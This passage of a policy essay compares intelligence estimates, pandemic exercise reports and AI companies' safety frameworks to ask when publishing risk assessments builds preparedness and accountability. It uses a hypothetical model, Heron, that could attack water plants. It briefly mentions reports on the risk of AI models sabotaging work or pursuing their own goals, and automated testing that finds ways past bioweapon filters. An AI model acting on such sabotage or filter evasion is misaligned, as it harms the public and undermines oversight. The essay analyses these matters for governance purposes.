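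A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on designing and building a weapon, along with secret work on converting and enriching uranium. This excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment, which the United Nations had imposed sanctions over because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Obtaining enough bomb-grade uranium is the slowest step towards a weapon. Iran could therefore have halted its "nuclear weapons program", in the footnote's sense, and still have been getting closer to a bomb.

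Few people took in the footnote, or the second half of the opening sentence, where the analysts judged that Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open. Iran's president called the estimate a "great victory". Bush later wrote that other governments lost enthusiasm for new sanctions. Yet the analysts had concluded that international pressure was the main reason for the halt.

McConnell thought he couldn't fix the wording once Bush had decided to publish. In Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009), he said any change would have brought accusations of manipulation. He said that with more warning, he would have begun by explaining that a nuclear weapons programme needs fissile material, a warhead and a delivery system, and that Iran had stopped only the design of the warhead.

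The Iraq and Iran cases went wrong in opposite ways. In 2002, officials rewrote the Iraq text for the public and removed much of the doubt. In 2007, they published the Iran text almost unchanged, with its doubts intact. But analysts had written it for experts who already knew that enrichment was continuing, so an accurate sentence could mislead readers who did not.

Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the Iran estimate as chairman of the NIC, defended it in an interview (Fingar and Bruno, *Fingar*). He said the judgments were sound and would have been the same if the estimate had been written for publication, but the analysts would have framed them differently. He also said critics were reacting to a two-and-a-half-page summary, while the 140-page estimate covered enrichment and missiles at length. Fingar (2009) added in *Reducing Uncertainty* that the analysts had meant to tell officials they had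 limited time but also a diplomatic option.

Fingar was right about the judgments, which later intelligence chiefs repeated until at least 2012, but his defence of the framing is less convincing. Treverton finds it hard to believe that the drafters didn't foresee how that first clause would affect Congress, even if the text had stayed secret. Publication shouldn't have been such a surprise either, since Congress had asked a year earlier for an unclassified summary, as long as it protected intelligence sources (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

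Bush had two reasons for publishing. The United States had used the 2005 judgment to win other countries' support against Iran, so it owed them the correction. He also expected a leak and wanted to get the facts out first. Vice President Dick Cheney said that week that "everything leaks." In a later essay, *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Fingar accepted the first reason but still argued for delaying the release of most assessments on controversial subjects.

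### Whether secrecy keeps analysts candid

McConnell's guidance warned that analysts who expected publication might "adopt less bold approaches". Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed, saying that authors would find it hard not to wonder how a sentence would read in the New York Times. Michael Tanji, who had contributed to more than one NIE, replied that public opinion was not a factor in writing them. Neither Jervis nor Tanji compared estimates written with and without publication in mind.

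The 2002 texts allow a rough comparison. The agencies admitted more doubt and printed more disagreement in the secret version than in the public one, which gives the candour argument some support. But McConnell feared that publication would make analysts timid, whereas the public version was bolder.

The secret version was also badly wrong. *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate committee found the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence. Analysts had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, but after the invasion investigators found no active programme.

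Even the classified account of the tubes made the agencies sound more united than they were. It said "most agencies" linked the tubes to a nuclear programme, but two of those agencies mainly collected intelligence and didn't analyse all the sources. The four that did were evenly split.

Many pressures on analysts come from inside the government, and secrecy does not remove them. Fingar said that intelligence agencies tend to overstate threats, partly to get busy officials to pay attention and partly to avoid blame for a missed warning. He thought this had contributed to the errors of 2002. A former deputy head of the CIA complained that negotiations between agencies watered judgments down. Analysts also had only three weeks to write the Iraq estimate, which probably hurt it more than any prospect of publication did.

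Some evidence suggests that analysts can deliver bad news in public. In February 2007, as Bush was sending more troops to Iraq, the agencies published key judgments that security there would keep getting worse without serious efforts to reverse the trend. According to McConnell, Congress had required a public version. The published judgments were frank, though nobody can tell whether a fully secret estimate would have been gloomier.

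Fingar's experience offers support for both publishing and withholding. For *Global Trends 2025*, an unclassified study of the world's long-term future, his staff showed drafts to outside experts, including foreigners, and he thought their comments improved it. Almost none of the information in a 2008 assessment of climate change was secret, but he kept the assessment classified because it named the countries least able to cope. Publishing the names could have insulted governments with which the United States was negotiating. Fingar gave Congress most of the other findings in public testimony.

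The climate case is a better argument for secrecy than Iraq is, because analysts could be blunt about particular countries and the public lost little except those countries' names. Secrecy helps much less against a mistake that most of the authors share. In the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes, the government's best experts had already raised the right objection, and the public needed to know who they were.

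### What carries over to AI assessments

A company that summarises its own assessment, as California's SB 53 allows, could omit the doubts in the same way. The Heron report concludes "with moderate confidence" that the risk of a serious attack is low. A press officer could shorten this to "Heron is a low-risk model" and think the meaning was the same. A company would usually be tempted to understate the danger because it wants to sell its model, whereas intelligence agencies fear missing a threat. It would help to require the public summary to repeat the confidence level of each judgment and report any dissent. Publishing the original text, with redactions checked by an outside reviewer, would be safer still.

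The problem of the Iran footnote could also recur. Suppose Heron's assessment opened with the statement that the model "cannot carry out autonomous cyberattacks", and a footnote defined "autonomous" to exclude any attack in which a person chose the target. Engineers at the company would understand the sentence, but a hospital manager might conclude that Heron couldn't hack.

McConnell eventually advised analysts to give key judgments enough context that they wouldn't mislead anyone if they became public. Treverton recommends assuming that they will. AI companies would benefit from following this advice even for documents they plan to keep private, because employees and officials leak information. For example, the public learned of the reported halt to CAISI's publications from unnamed sources rather than an announcement.

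Officials can also mislead by choosing which assessments to release, as when a government publishes mainly on a rival's models. They have less room to do this if a rule settles what must be published before the results are known. SB 53 partly sets such a rule by requiring a large developer to publish a summary of its assessments with each new model, whatever the results.

AI risk assessments differ most from intelligence estimates in how well outsiders can check the evidence. The CIA can't show the public an agent or an intercepted call without risking the source. Outsiders can often repeat a test on an AI model once it is on sale, and they can do more if its weights are public. A company that distorts a test score therefore runs a real risk of being caught, which weakens the argument that only secrecy keeps authors honest.

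But outsiders can't repeat tests on a model that the company uses only internally, or tests whose questions are secret. They also can't easily check a judgment that depends on staff surveys or internal monitoring. The candour argument is stronger for these parts of an assessment, because outsiders are less likely to catch an author who softens the text.

An NIE also has several authors, who have different expertise, rival loyalties, and a legal way to dissent. A company's risk assessment presents only the company's view. An external reviewer can supply some of the missing disagreement, as METR has done with Anthropic's reports.

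### Whether there is an estimate on advanced AI

There is no public sign that the agencies have written an NIE on frontier AI, though a secret one may exist. The closest known request is the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), a bill that two members introduced that December. It would require the director of national intelligence to send Congress an NIE on Chinese AI systems within 180 days, including their biases and their possible use for surveillance and foreign influence. An intelligence bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), dated May, has seven sections on AI, but none of their titles mentions an NIE.

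The agencies have made some public judgments about AI. AI was a major theme of their annual threat assessment in March 2026, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* reports that the United States and its four closest intelligence allies later warned that frontier models would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months.

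An NIE could add recorded dissents and explicit confidence levels. But NIEs deal with foreign developments, so one on AI would probably contain little about the risks of American models. The House bill also doesn't call for an unclassified summary, so the public might not see the estimate even if Congress passed the bill.

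## Whether the public panics and whether withheld warnings are acted on

Intelligence agencies withhold estimates mainly to protect their sources and their governments' policies. When officials who plan for disasters withhold warnings, it is often because they fear that people will panic. If that fear is mistaken, withholding a warning deprives people of the chance to prepare without benefiting them.

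### What disaster researchers mean by panic

Panic differs from ordinary fear or flight because it involves over-reaction, as Social Science Space's *Looking at Emergencies and Disasters During COVID* explains. People often use the word more loosely, for almost any frightened behaviour. Someone who tramples a neighbour to escape a burning building when three doors are open is over-reacting, unlike someone who is frightened and simply runs out.

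The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, reviewed the studies of such flight in *The Sociology of Panic*. They showed that it is very rare, even in situations where one might expect it. The center's researchers studied more than 500 events and found that panic had very little practical importance, according to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*. Several conditions usually have to occur together before people panic:

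- They think they are about to be trapped in a confined space.
- The ways out seem to be closing quickly.
- Running seems to be the only way to survive.
- Nobody is there to help.

People who have no way out at all, such as the crew of a sunken submarine, tend not to panic.

People more often react too slowly than panic. *Understanding mass panic and other collective responses to threat and disaster* (2005) reports that people in danger typically look for familiar people and places, and may flee so late that they risk their lives. Many survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack made phone calls, collected their belongings or shut down their computers before heading for the stairs.

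Hardly any of the conditions for panic apply to someone reading an alarming AI assessment at home. But most research on panic is about people in immediate physical danger, so it is a weaker guide to slower reactions, such as emptying a bank account.

Officials can over-react too. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, distinguish elites who fear panic, elites who cause it and elites who panic themselves. Their argument, which they call "evocative, not definitive", draws partly on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, for example, the mayor of New Orleans ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and go after looters. The sociologist Kathleen Tierney and her colleagues later argued that exaggerated reports of lawlessness had driven this kind of response. A secret AI assessment might have a similar effect on the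 few officials who read it, and nobody outside the group could tell them they were over-reacting.

### Runs, hoarding and market falls

The fear of panic is much more reasonable where people compete for something scarce. Suppose a bank holds 100 deposits of $1,000 each but can raise only $60,000 at short notice. A depositor who expects more than 60 others to withdraw their money should try to withdraw first. If enough depositors do this, the bank fails, even though each of them acted sensibly.

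On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed to raise capital. The next day, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. More than 90% of the deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to hurry. The bank was already in trouble, but its accurate disclosure determined when it failed.

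Hoarding works in a similar way. SHP's *Far from the madding crowd* points out that media reports of panic-buying petrol led to more of it. Anyone who hears that others are panic-buying has a reason to fill up before the petrol runs out. In 2012, when British tanker drivers were considering a strike, a minister advised people to keep some petrol in a can at home. Long queues formed at petrol stations, though the strike never took place.

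Publication can also calm a panic. In May 2009, US regulators published the results of stress tests on the 19 largest American banks and named ten that together needed about $75 billion more capital. Naming weak banks during a financial crisis could have started runs, but investors became more confident and the banks raised most of the money privately. The Treasury's promise of capital to any bank that couldn't find it elsewhere must have helped.

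Share prices may fall because investors have learned something rather than because they have panicked. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value after investors took notice of a cheap and capable model from DeepSeek. They were reacting to news about cost and capability, not to a risk assessment, so the fall is weak evidence of how markets would react to one. If an assessment lowered a developer's share price by showing that its safeguards were poor, that would be a useful penalty.

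An author should therefore worry most about findings that could make many people rush for the same scarce thing. If Heron could break into customers' accounts at one particular bank, publishing the bank's name might start a run on it. The company could withhold the name, as with the valve flaw, until the bank had fixed the weakness.

### Playing down Covid-19

On 7 February 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the new coronavirus spread through the air and was deadlier than even "strenuous flus". Later that month, he told the public that it would one day disappear "like a miracle". In another recorded interview, on 19 March, he told Woodward that he "wanted to always play it down" because he didn't want to create a panic. The public heard the recordings only in September, shortly before Woodward's book came out, and critics complained that Woodward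 had withheld the information too.

Trump's reassurances about COVID-19 didn't keep people calm for long. By mid-March 2020, shoppers had stripped many American stores of toilet paper, and by 23 March the S&P 500 had fallen by about a third from its February peak. Much of this would probably have happened whatever Trump had said. But people who had heard in late February that the virus would disappear had less time to prepare, and less reason to believe the government when its advice changed.

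One official, Nancy Messonnier of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, did warn the public on 25 February that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. Share prices fell that day, as they had the day before. She was right, and anyone who listened had two or three weeks to arrange childcare or refill a prescription before most schools closed.

A president facing an election also has other reasons to play down bad news.

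### What frightening messages do

People who don't panic may still do nothing, so it matters whether alarming information gets them to act. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled experiments on 248 samples, with 27,372 people in all. The experimenters had shown some people a more frightening message than others, then compared the two groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues expressed each difference as:

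> d = (average of the frightened group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

The average d was 0.29, a fairly small effect. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message did better than the average member of the comparison group. If the message had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

The effect was larger when the message assured people that they could carry out the advice, or that the advice would work (d = 0.43), than when it did not (d = 0.21). The effect was also 0.43 for advice that people had to follow only once, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for advice they had to keep following, such as exercising. Messages had a clear effect on behaviour when they stressed both the severity of a danger and the reader's own exposure to it, but not when they stressed severity alone. Very frightening messages had no measurably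 greater effect than moderately frightening ones, though this comparison rests on only 21 samples.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes other researchers' opposing view that such messages make people defensive and work only in rare cases. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that experiment, a flipchart with a frightening message led to no more tetanus vaccinations than one without.

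Most of this evidence comes from health experiments, so it applies only loosely to AI, but it suggests that an assessment will be most useful to people who can take a specific action in response. The manager of a water plant can disconnect a controller from the internet in an afternoon. A resident who reads that Heron might help somebody attack the plant can do little beyond storing some water, and may reasonably ignore the warning.

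### How people react to warnings about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how 10,800 people reacted to AI news in three online experiments in 2024. Most participants were American and the rest British. Everyone except a control group saw five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group saw no headlines.

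The headlines about catastrophe made participants rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases fall far short of panic, and participants remained more worried about immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that alarming stories might still change what regulators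 and funders pay attention to, which the experiments didn't measure.

These participants read a few headlines and answered questions. A government announcement that a particular model could shut down water supplies might affect people more, but the public has already given the danger some thought. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. In a June 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Chatbot use rose among Americans even as concern grew. People can evidently worry about AI for years and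 carry on as usual, and emergency planners should be more concerned about this than about panic.

### Exercise Cygnus

Pandemic exercises are a good test of whether publication helps people prepare, because governments found serious weaknesses in their plans, often withheld the findings, and then faced a real pandemic.

In October 2016, more than 950 British officials and emergency planners spent three days rehearsing for a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. They included people from the health service, 13 government departments, the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together councils, police and other emergency services. The exercise was set in the seventh week of a pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. A vaccine had been ordered but had not arrived.

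Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) concluded that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 lessons. Some organisations had no plan, and some plans referred to bodies that no longer existed. Local planners doubted that the care system could cope if hospitals cleared beds by moving patients into social care.

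The report also criticised officials for relying on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would react. They had discussed mass burials and rationing treatment across the population, but there was little sign that they had considered how people would respond to hearing about either. Officials who haven't studied how the public would react have a weak basis for withholding information on those grounds.

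The government didn't publish the report. According to Peters, in *Lloyd*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the lessons were kept secret from local government. Some councils must have known some of what happened through the forums that took part. But English councils arrange most publicly funded social care, so they were among those who most needed the report. In March 2020, the Daily Telegraph quoted an unnamed former official who said the findings had been thought too terrifying to reveal. The Guardian published a leaked copy that May, and the government released the report in the autumn.

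In about a month from mid-March 2020, English hospitals discharged around 25,000 patients into care homes, many without a Covid test. Cygnus had warned about the homes' capacity, but not specifically about patients bringing in the infection.

### Why the lessons of Cygnus went unused

The people who could have acted on the report had read it. Ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out its recommendations by 2018. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete in June 2020. The board had finished a draft emergency bill and some of the work on handling large numbers of deaths, but not its planning for extra demand on hospitals and social care or its review of the 2011 national flu strategy.

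Much of the work had stopped because officials moved to Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Scotland's equivalent board didn't meet between November 2018 and June 2019. The Welsh board was apparently waiting for London to update the strategy first. Yellowhammer did give the government more staff and a better understanding of medical supply chains. The Inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

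The Inquiry also blamed bureaucracy and the rapid turnover of staff. Similar weaknesses had appeared repeatedly in exercises since 2003, and officials had responded with more documents. The Inquiry listed a lack of openness only as a "possible cause", saying that wider publication might have prompted comment from outsiders.

This caution seems right. Publishing the report would not have given the board more staff, but an opposition politician or a care-home association with a copy could have asked each year how many of the 22 lessons were complete. Ministers would then have found it harder to move the staff elsewhere unnoticed.

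Outsiders might also have noticed what the plans left out. Cygnus was about flu, and the Inquiry criticised the government for having no adequate plan for large-scale contact tracing or quarantine. Exercise Alice, held earlier in 2016, dealt with the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome and raised both subjects, but the public didn't see its report until 2021. However, the 2011 strategy was public for more than eight years before Covid. Anyone could have pointed out that it was mostly about flu, and publication didn't get it fixed.

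### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists brought a new flu virus back from China, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Twelve states took part, along with many federal agencies and hospitals.

Participants disagreed about which federal agency was in charge. States had trouble getting equipment, and the country couldn't quickly make enough masks and other protective supplies. Officials marked the draft report of October 2019 "not to be disclosed", and the public learned of its findings when the New York Times published it on 19 March 2020.

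Secrecy probably mattered less in the United States than in Britain. The country confirmed its first Covid case in January 2020, about three months after the draft. That left too little time to build mask factories, even if Congress had read the report and approved the money immediately. The White House cited a September 2019 order on flu vaccines as one result of the exercise. But a hospital that had seen the draft could have bought extra masks in the autumn, while they were still cheap.

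### Published warnings that governments neglected

Governments also neglected public warnings. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk* in September 2019, three months before the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan. The report warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. The board asked governments to spend more and to name someone to coordinate preparations, but it had no power to make them do so.

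In October 2019, two American research organisations and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which compared 195 countries' readiness for epidemics. They warned that no country was fully prepared, and the average score was about 40 out of 100. But the United States came first, with 83.5, and Britain came second. On 26 February 2020, Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a press conference as evidence that the United States was ready.

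The same index had placed the United States near the bottom for access to healthcare, but most people saw only the overall ranking. A company that ranked first on AI safety could use its rank in the same way, even if every company had done badly. An assessor who publishes a ranking should also publish a minimum standard and name the companies that fail it.

Experiencing a catastrophe doesn't guarantee action either. *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026) reported in September that many world leaders had little interest in preparing for the next pandemic, barely three years after the last one ended.

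### The Covid-19 Inquiry and Exercise Pegasus

The Inquiry wanted governments to publish their findings and action plans after every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevented it. Under the seventh of its *Inquiry Recommendations*, a government would publish its findings within three months of the end of an exercise and, within six months, an action plan with specific steps and the body responsible for each. Everyone involved in emergency planning could find these documents in a single online archive.

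The eighth recommendation asks each government to report to its legislature at least every three years. The report would list which recommendations the government had accepted or rejected, with a timetable and progress for the accepted ones. A member of parliament could use it to find the 14 unfinished lessons without waiting for an inquiry.

In its reply of January 2025, the UK Government acknowledged that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. It has since promised to communicate the findings of its next big exercise. But it rejected part of the Inquiry's advice about who should lead. The Inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government, to lead on emergencies that affect the whole country. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) describes a compromise in which it leads jointly with the department closest to the problem.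 This keeps specialists involved, but it also makes it easier for each department to blame the other.

The next exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025. A minister had called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025). The invented virus was an enterovirus, from a family that usually causes mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis, so officials couldn't rely on their flu plans. The last of the three main phases ended on 5 November, and the government planned a further phase on recovery for summer 2026.

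A three-month deadline counted from November would have fallen in February 2026, but Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026) records a promise to publish the report the following winter. Officials can argue that the exercise didn't end until the recovery phase, but a winter report would probably miss the deadline even then. They used early findings in the new *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the one from 2011, so the government can learn from an exercise before it publishes the results. The public has to wait to find out which weaknesses Pegasus exposed and whether the strategy deals with them.

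### The National Risk Register

Britain also publishes a National Risk Register, which the Cabinet Office calls the "public-facing version" of its secret National Security Risk Assessment. The assessment covers the most serious acute risks to the country. The government has published registers since 2008. Recent editions describe a reasonable worst case for each risk and rate its likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5. They leave out details that might help an attacker.

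An entry based on the Heron assessment might describe an AI-assisted attack that cut off water to a large town for a week, and give it a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3. A council could use that to decide how much bottled water to store without needing to know which model or valve was involved.

When Cygnus took place, pandemic flu was at the top of the register. Officials had published that ranking for years without causing a panic, but publishing it hadn't made the country ready either. The public could read how dangerous a pandemic would be, while the finding that Britain couldn't cope with one remained secret. A report on readiness is harder for a government to publish because it implies that somebody has failed to do their job. It is also more useful to voters than a report on the danger, because they can use it to demand a better plan.

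AI assessments often have a similar gap. A statement that models can now attack water plants describes the danger, but to judge readiness, people would also need to know how many plants could withstand such an attack. Most of the companies that write these assessments have no way to find out, so governments would have to test the plants.

### An owner, a deadline and a budget

Publishing a warning tells people outside the government that a problem exists and lets them complain if nobody fixes it, but somebody still has to do the work. The Readiness Board had a deadline but couldn't keep its staff. Participants in Crimson Contagion didn't know who was in charge, and the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board could only advise. The Inquiry's recommendations would give each task an owner and a timetable, but they don't require a government to set aside money.

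The response to the Year 2000 problem had all of these. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers warned publicly that these machines might fail on 1 January 2000. Nobody could postpone that deadline. US federal agencies put managers in charge of repairs, spent more than $8 billion and reported their progress. A congressional subcommittee publicly graded them. A 1998 law encouraged companies to share information about their readiness by limiting its use against them in court. The Federal Reserve set aside about $50 billion in extra cash in case people rushed to withdraw their savings, but they mostly didn't.

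Few computers failed seriously when the year 2000 arrived. Some countries that had spent much less on repairs also had few problems, so part of the work may have been unnecessary. But several years of alarming public reports had led to a great deal of repair work and very little panic.

AI risks rarely come with such a clear date, so a government would have to choose one. For Heron, it could ask the water regulator to get vulnerable controllers disconnected by 31 March and give small towns money to hire engineers. If the government published that plan, a local reporter could ask the regulator on 1 April how many plants were still connected.

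## Whether published company frameworks and risk reports create accountability

In theory, a company's safety framework gives outsiders something to check, just as the published plan for the water plants does. Suppose Heron's developer had promised never to sell a model that took over more than 5 of 20 simulated plants. If it then sold Heron, the published result of 7 in 20 would show that it had broken its promise, and customers, regulators or its own staff could hold it accountable.

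Published frameworks and risk reports create accountability only if a company's promises are specific enough to break, outsiders can tell whether the company kept them, and the company faces consequences for breaking them. But the company writes the promises, holds most of the evidence and can change the wording later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since published similar ones. Anthropic's policy set out capability levels and the protections each required. The company would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

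In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of small breaches of its own rules. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that none of the breaches had created more than minimal risk. It also relaxed some of the rules it had broken, including the interval between tests, which it extended from three months to six.

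In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protecting models from theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees capable of such a theft didn't much affect the risk. That may be true, but Anthropic first applied the standard eight days later, to Claude Opus 4, so outsiders had little time to dispute the argument.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, explains the company's reasons. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger very costly measures or even a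 pause. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved stronger ones, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, to a list of industry-wide recommendations that it doesn't promise to follow alone.

The promise had been weaker than many people thought. Since October 2024, a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, but say the company let people believe the commitment was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

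The timing also looks bad. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had crossed this threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The public lost little information at the time, because Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that included much of the same material.

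### What Anthropic offered in exchange

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades itself. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honour. They also valued the risk reports for covering some models used only inside the company and explaining why Anthropic decided to go ahead. No other frontier company was doing this in a structured way in March 2026.

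A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took a danger seriously, and they still doubted that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would do the same. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything more in return.

The roadmap goals vary in how much they demand. One was for Anthropic to build an internal system that found ways past the company's bioweapon filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic announced that it had met the goal on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic had published the test and the deadline in advance, but it made the comparison itself. Another goal was only to launch some ambitious research projects on security, which the company did within six weeks.

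In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving models able to automate AI research. The company would delay if it had such a model, or was about to have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. It would also delay if all its competitors with such models had strong safeguards and its own safeguards were worse. An outsider would find it very hard to show that Anthropic had broken either promise, because both depend on what the company believes about its rivals' unpublished work.

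### Thresholds that change

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026. One revision strengthened oversight by letting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Three changed the wording of a threshold.

In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" people develop such weapons to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. As The Next Web points out, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its models may give significant help to people developing such weapons but do not meet the new threshold. So the models might have crossed the old one. Anthropic says the new wording better describes the danger it is worried about. It may be right, but a company could give the same reason for changing any threshold it was about to cross.

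The July revision concerned the threshold for automated research. If AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools restored it to normal, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress. Under the July wording, this doesn't cross the threshold, because overall progress has not sped up. Anthropic argues that the trend might then simply continue rather than accelerate.

thezvi expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be careful with an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed one. If so, thresholds tell readers something about how a company thinks, but they can't tell anyone in advance what it will do.

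Anthropic at least publishes a log of changes to its framework. Elon Musk's company xAI did worse. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to publish

OpenAI's promises, described earlier, mainly concern what it publishes when it releases a model. Google DeepMind promised less in its 2025 framework. If a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed a serious risk that the company hadn't dealt with, the company would "aim" to inform the appropriate government authorities, and might consider telling other organisations. Because the framework states only an aim, the company could fail to inform the authorities without clearly breaking a promise.

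### Grading the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how much of this language is firm. Researchers scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines the most risk it will accept. Commitments worded "we will" scored higher than those worded "we may consider". The overall score gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

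| Company | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. SaferAI concluded that the frameworks are often worded too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

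The scores measure what companies promise, so a company that wrote a strong framework and ignored it would still score well. SaferAI had helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, from before the company dropped the pause.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, covers disclosure more broadly. It awards up to 100 points, one for each question a company answers adequately. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic gets training data by crawling the web, from its own products, under licence, from human annotators and from other models. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The index had added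 questions and companies, so the fall doesn't prove that individual companies became more secretive. Many of the questions also have little to do with catastrophic risk, so IBM's score doesn't show that its models are the safest.

### Late and missing reports

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. SaferAI lists six companies that had not done so by late 2025, including the French company Mistral and Zhipu, now known as Z.ai.

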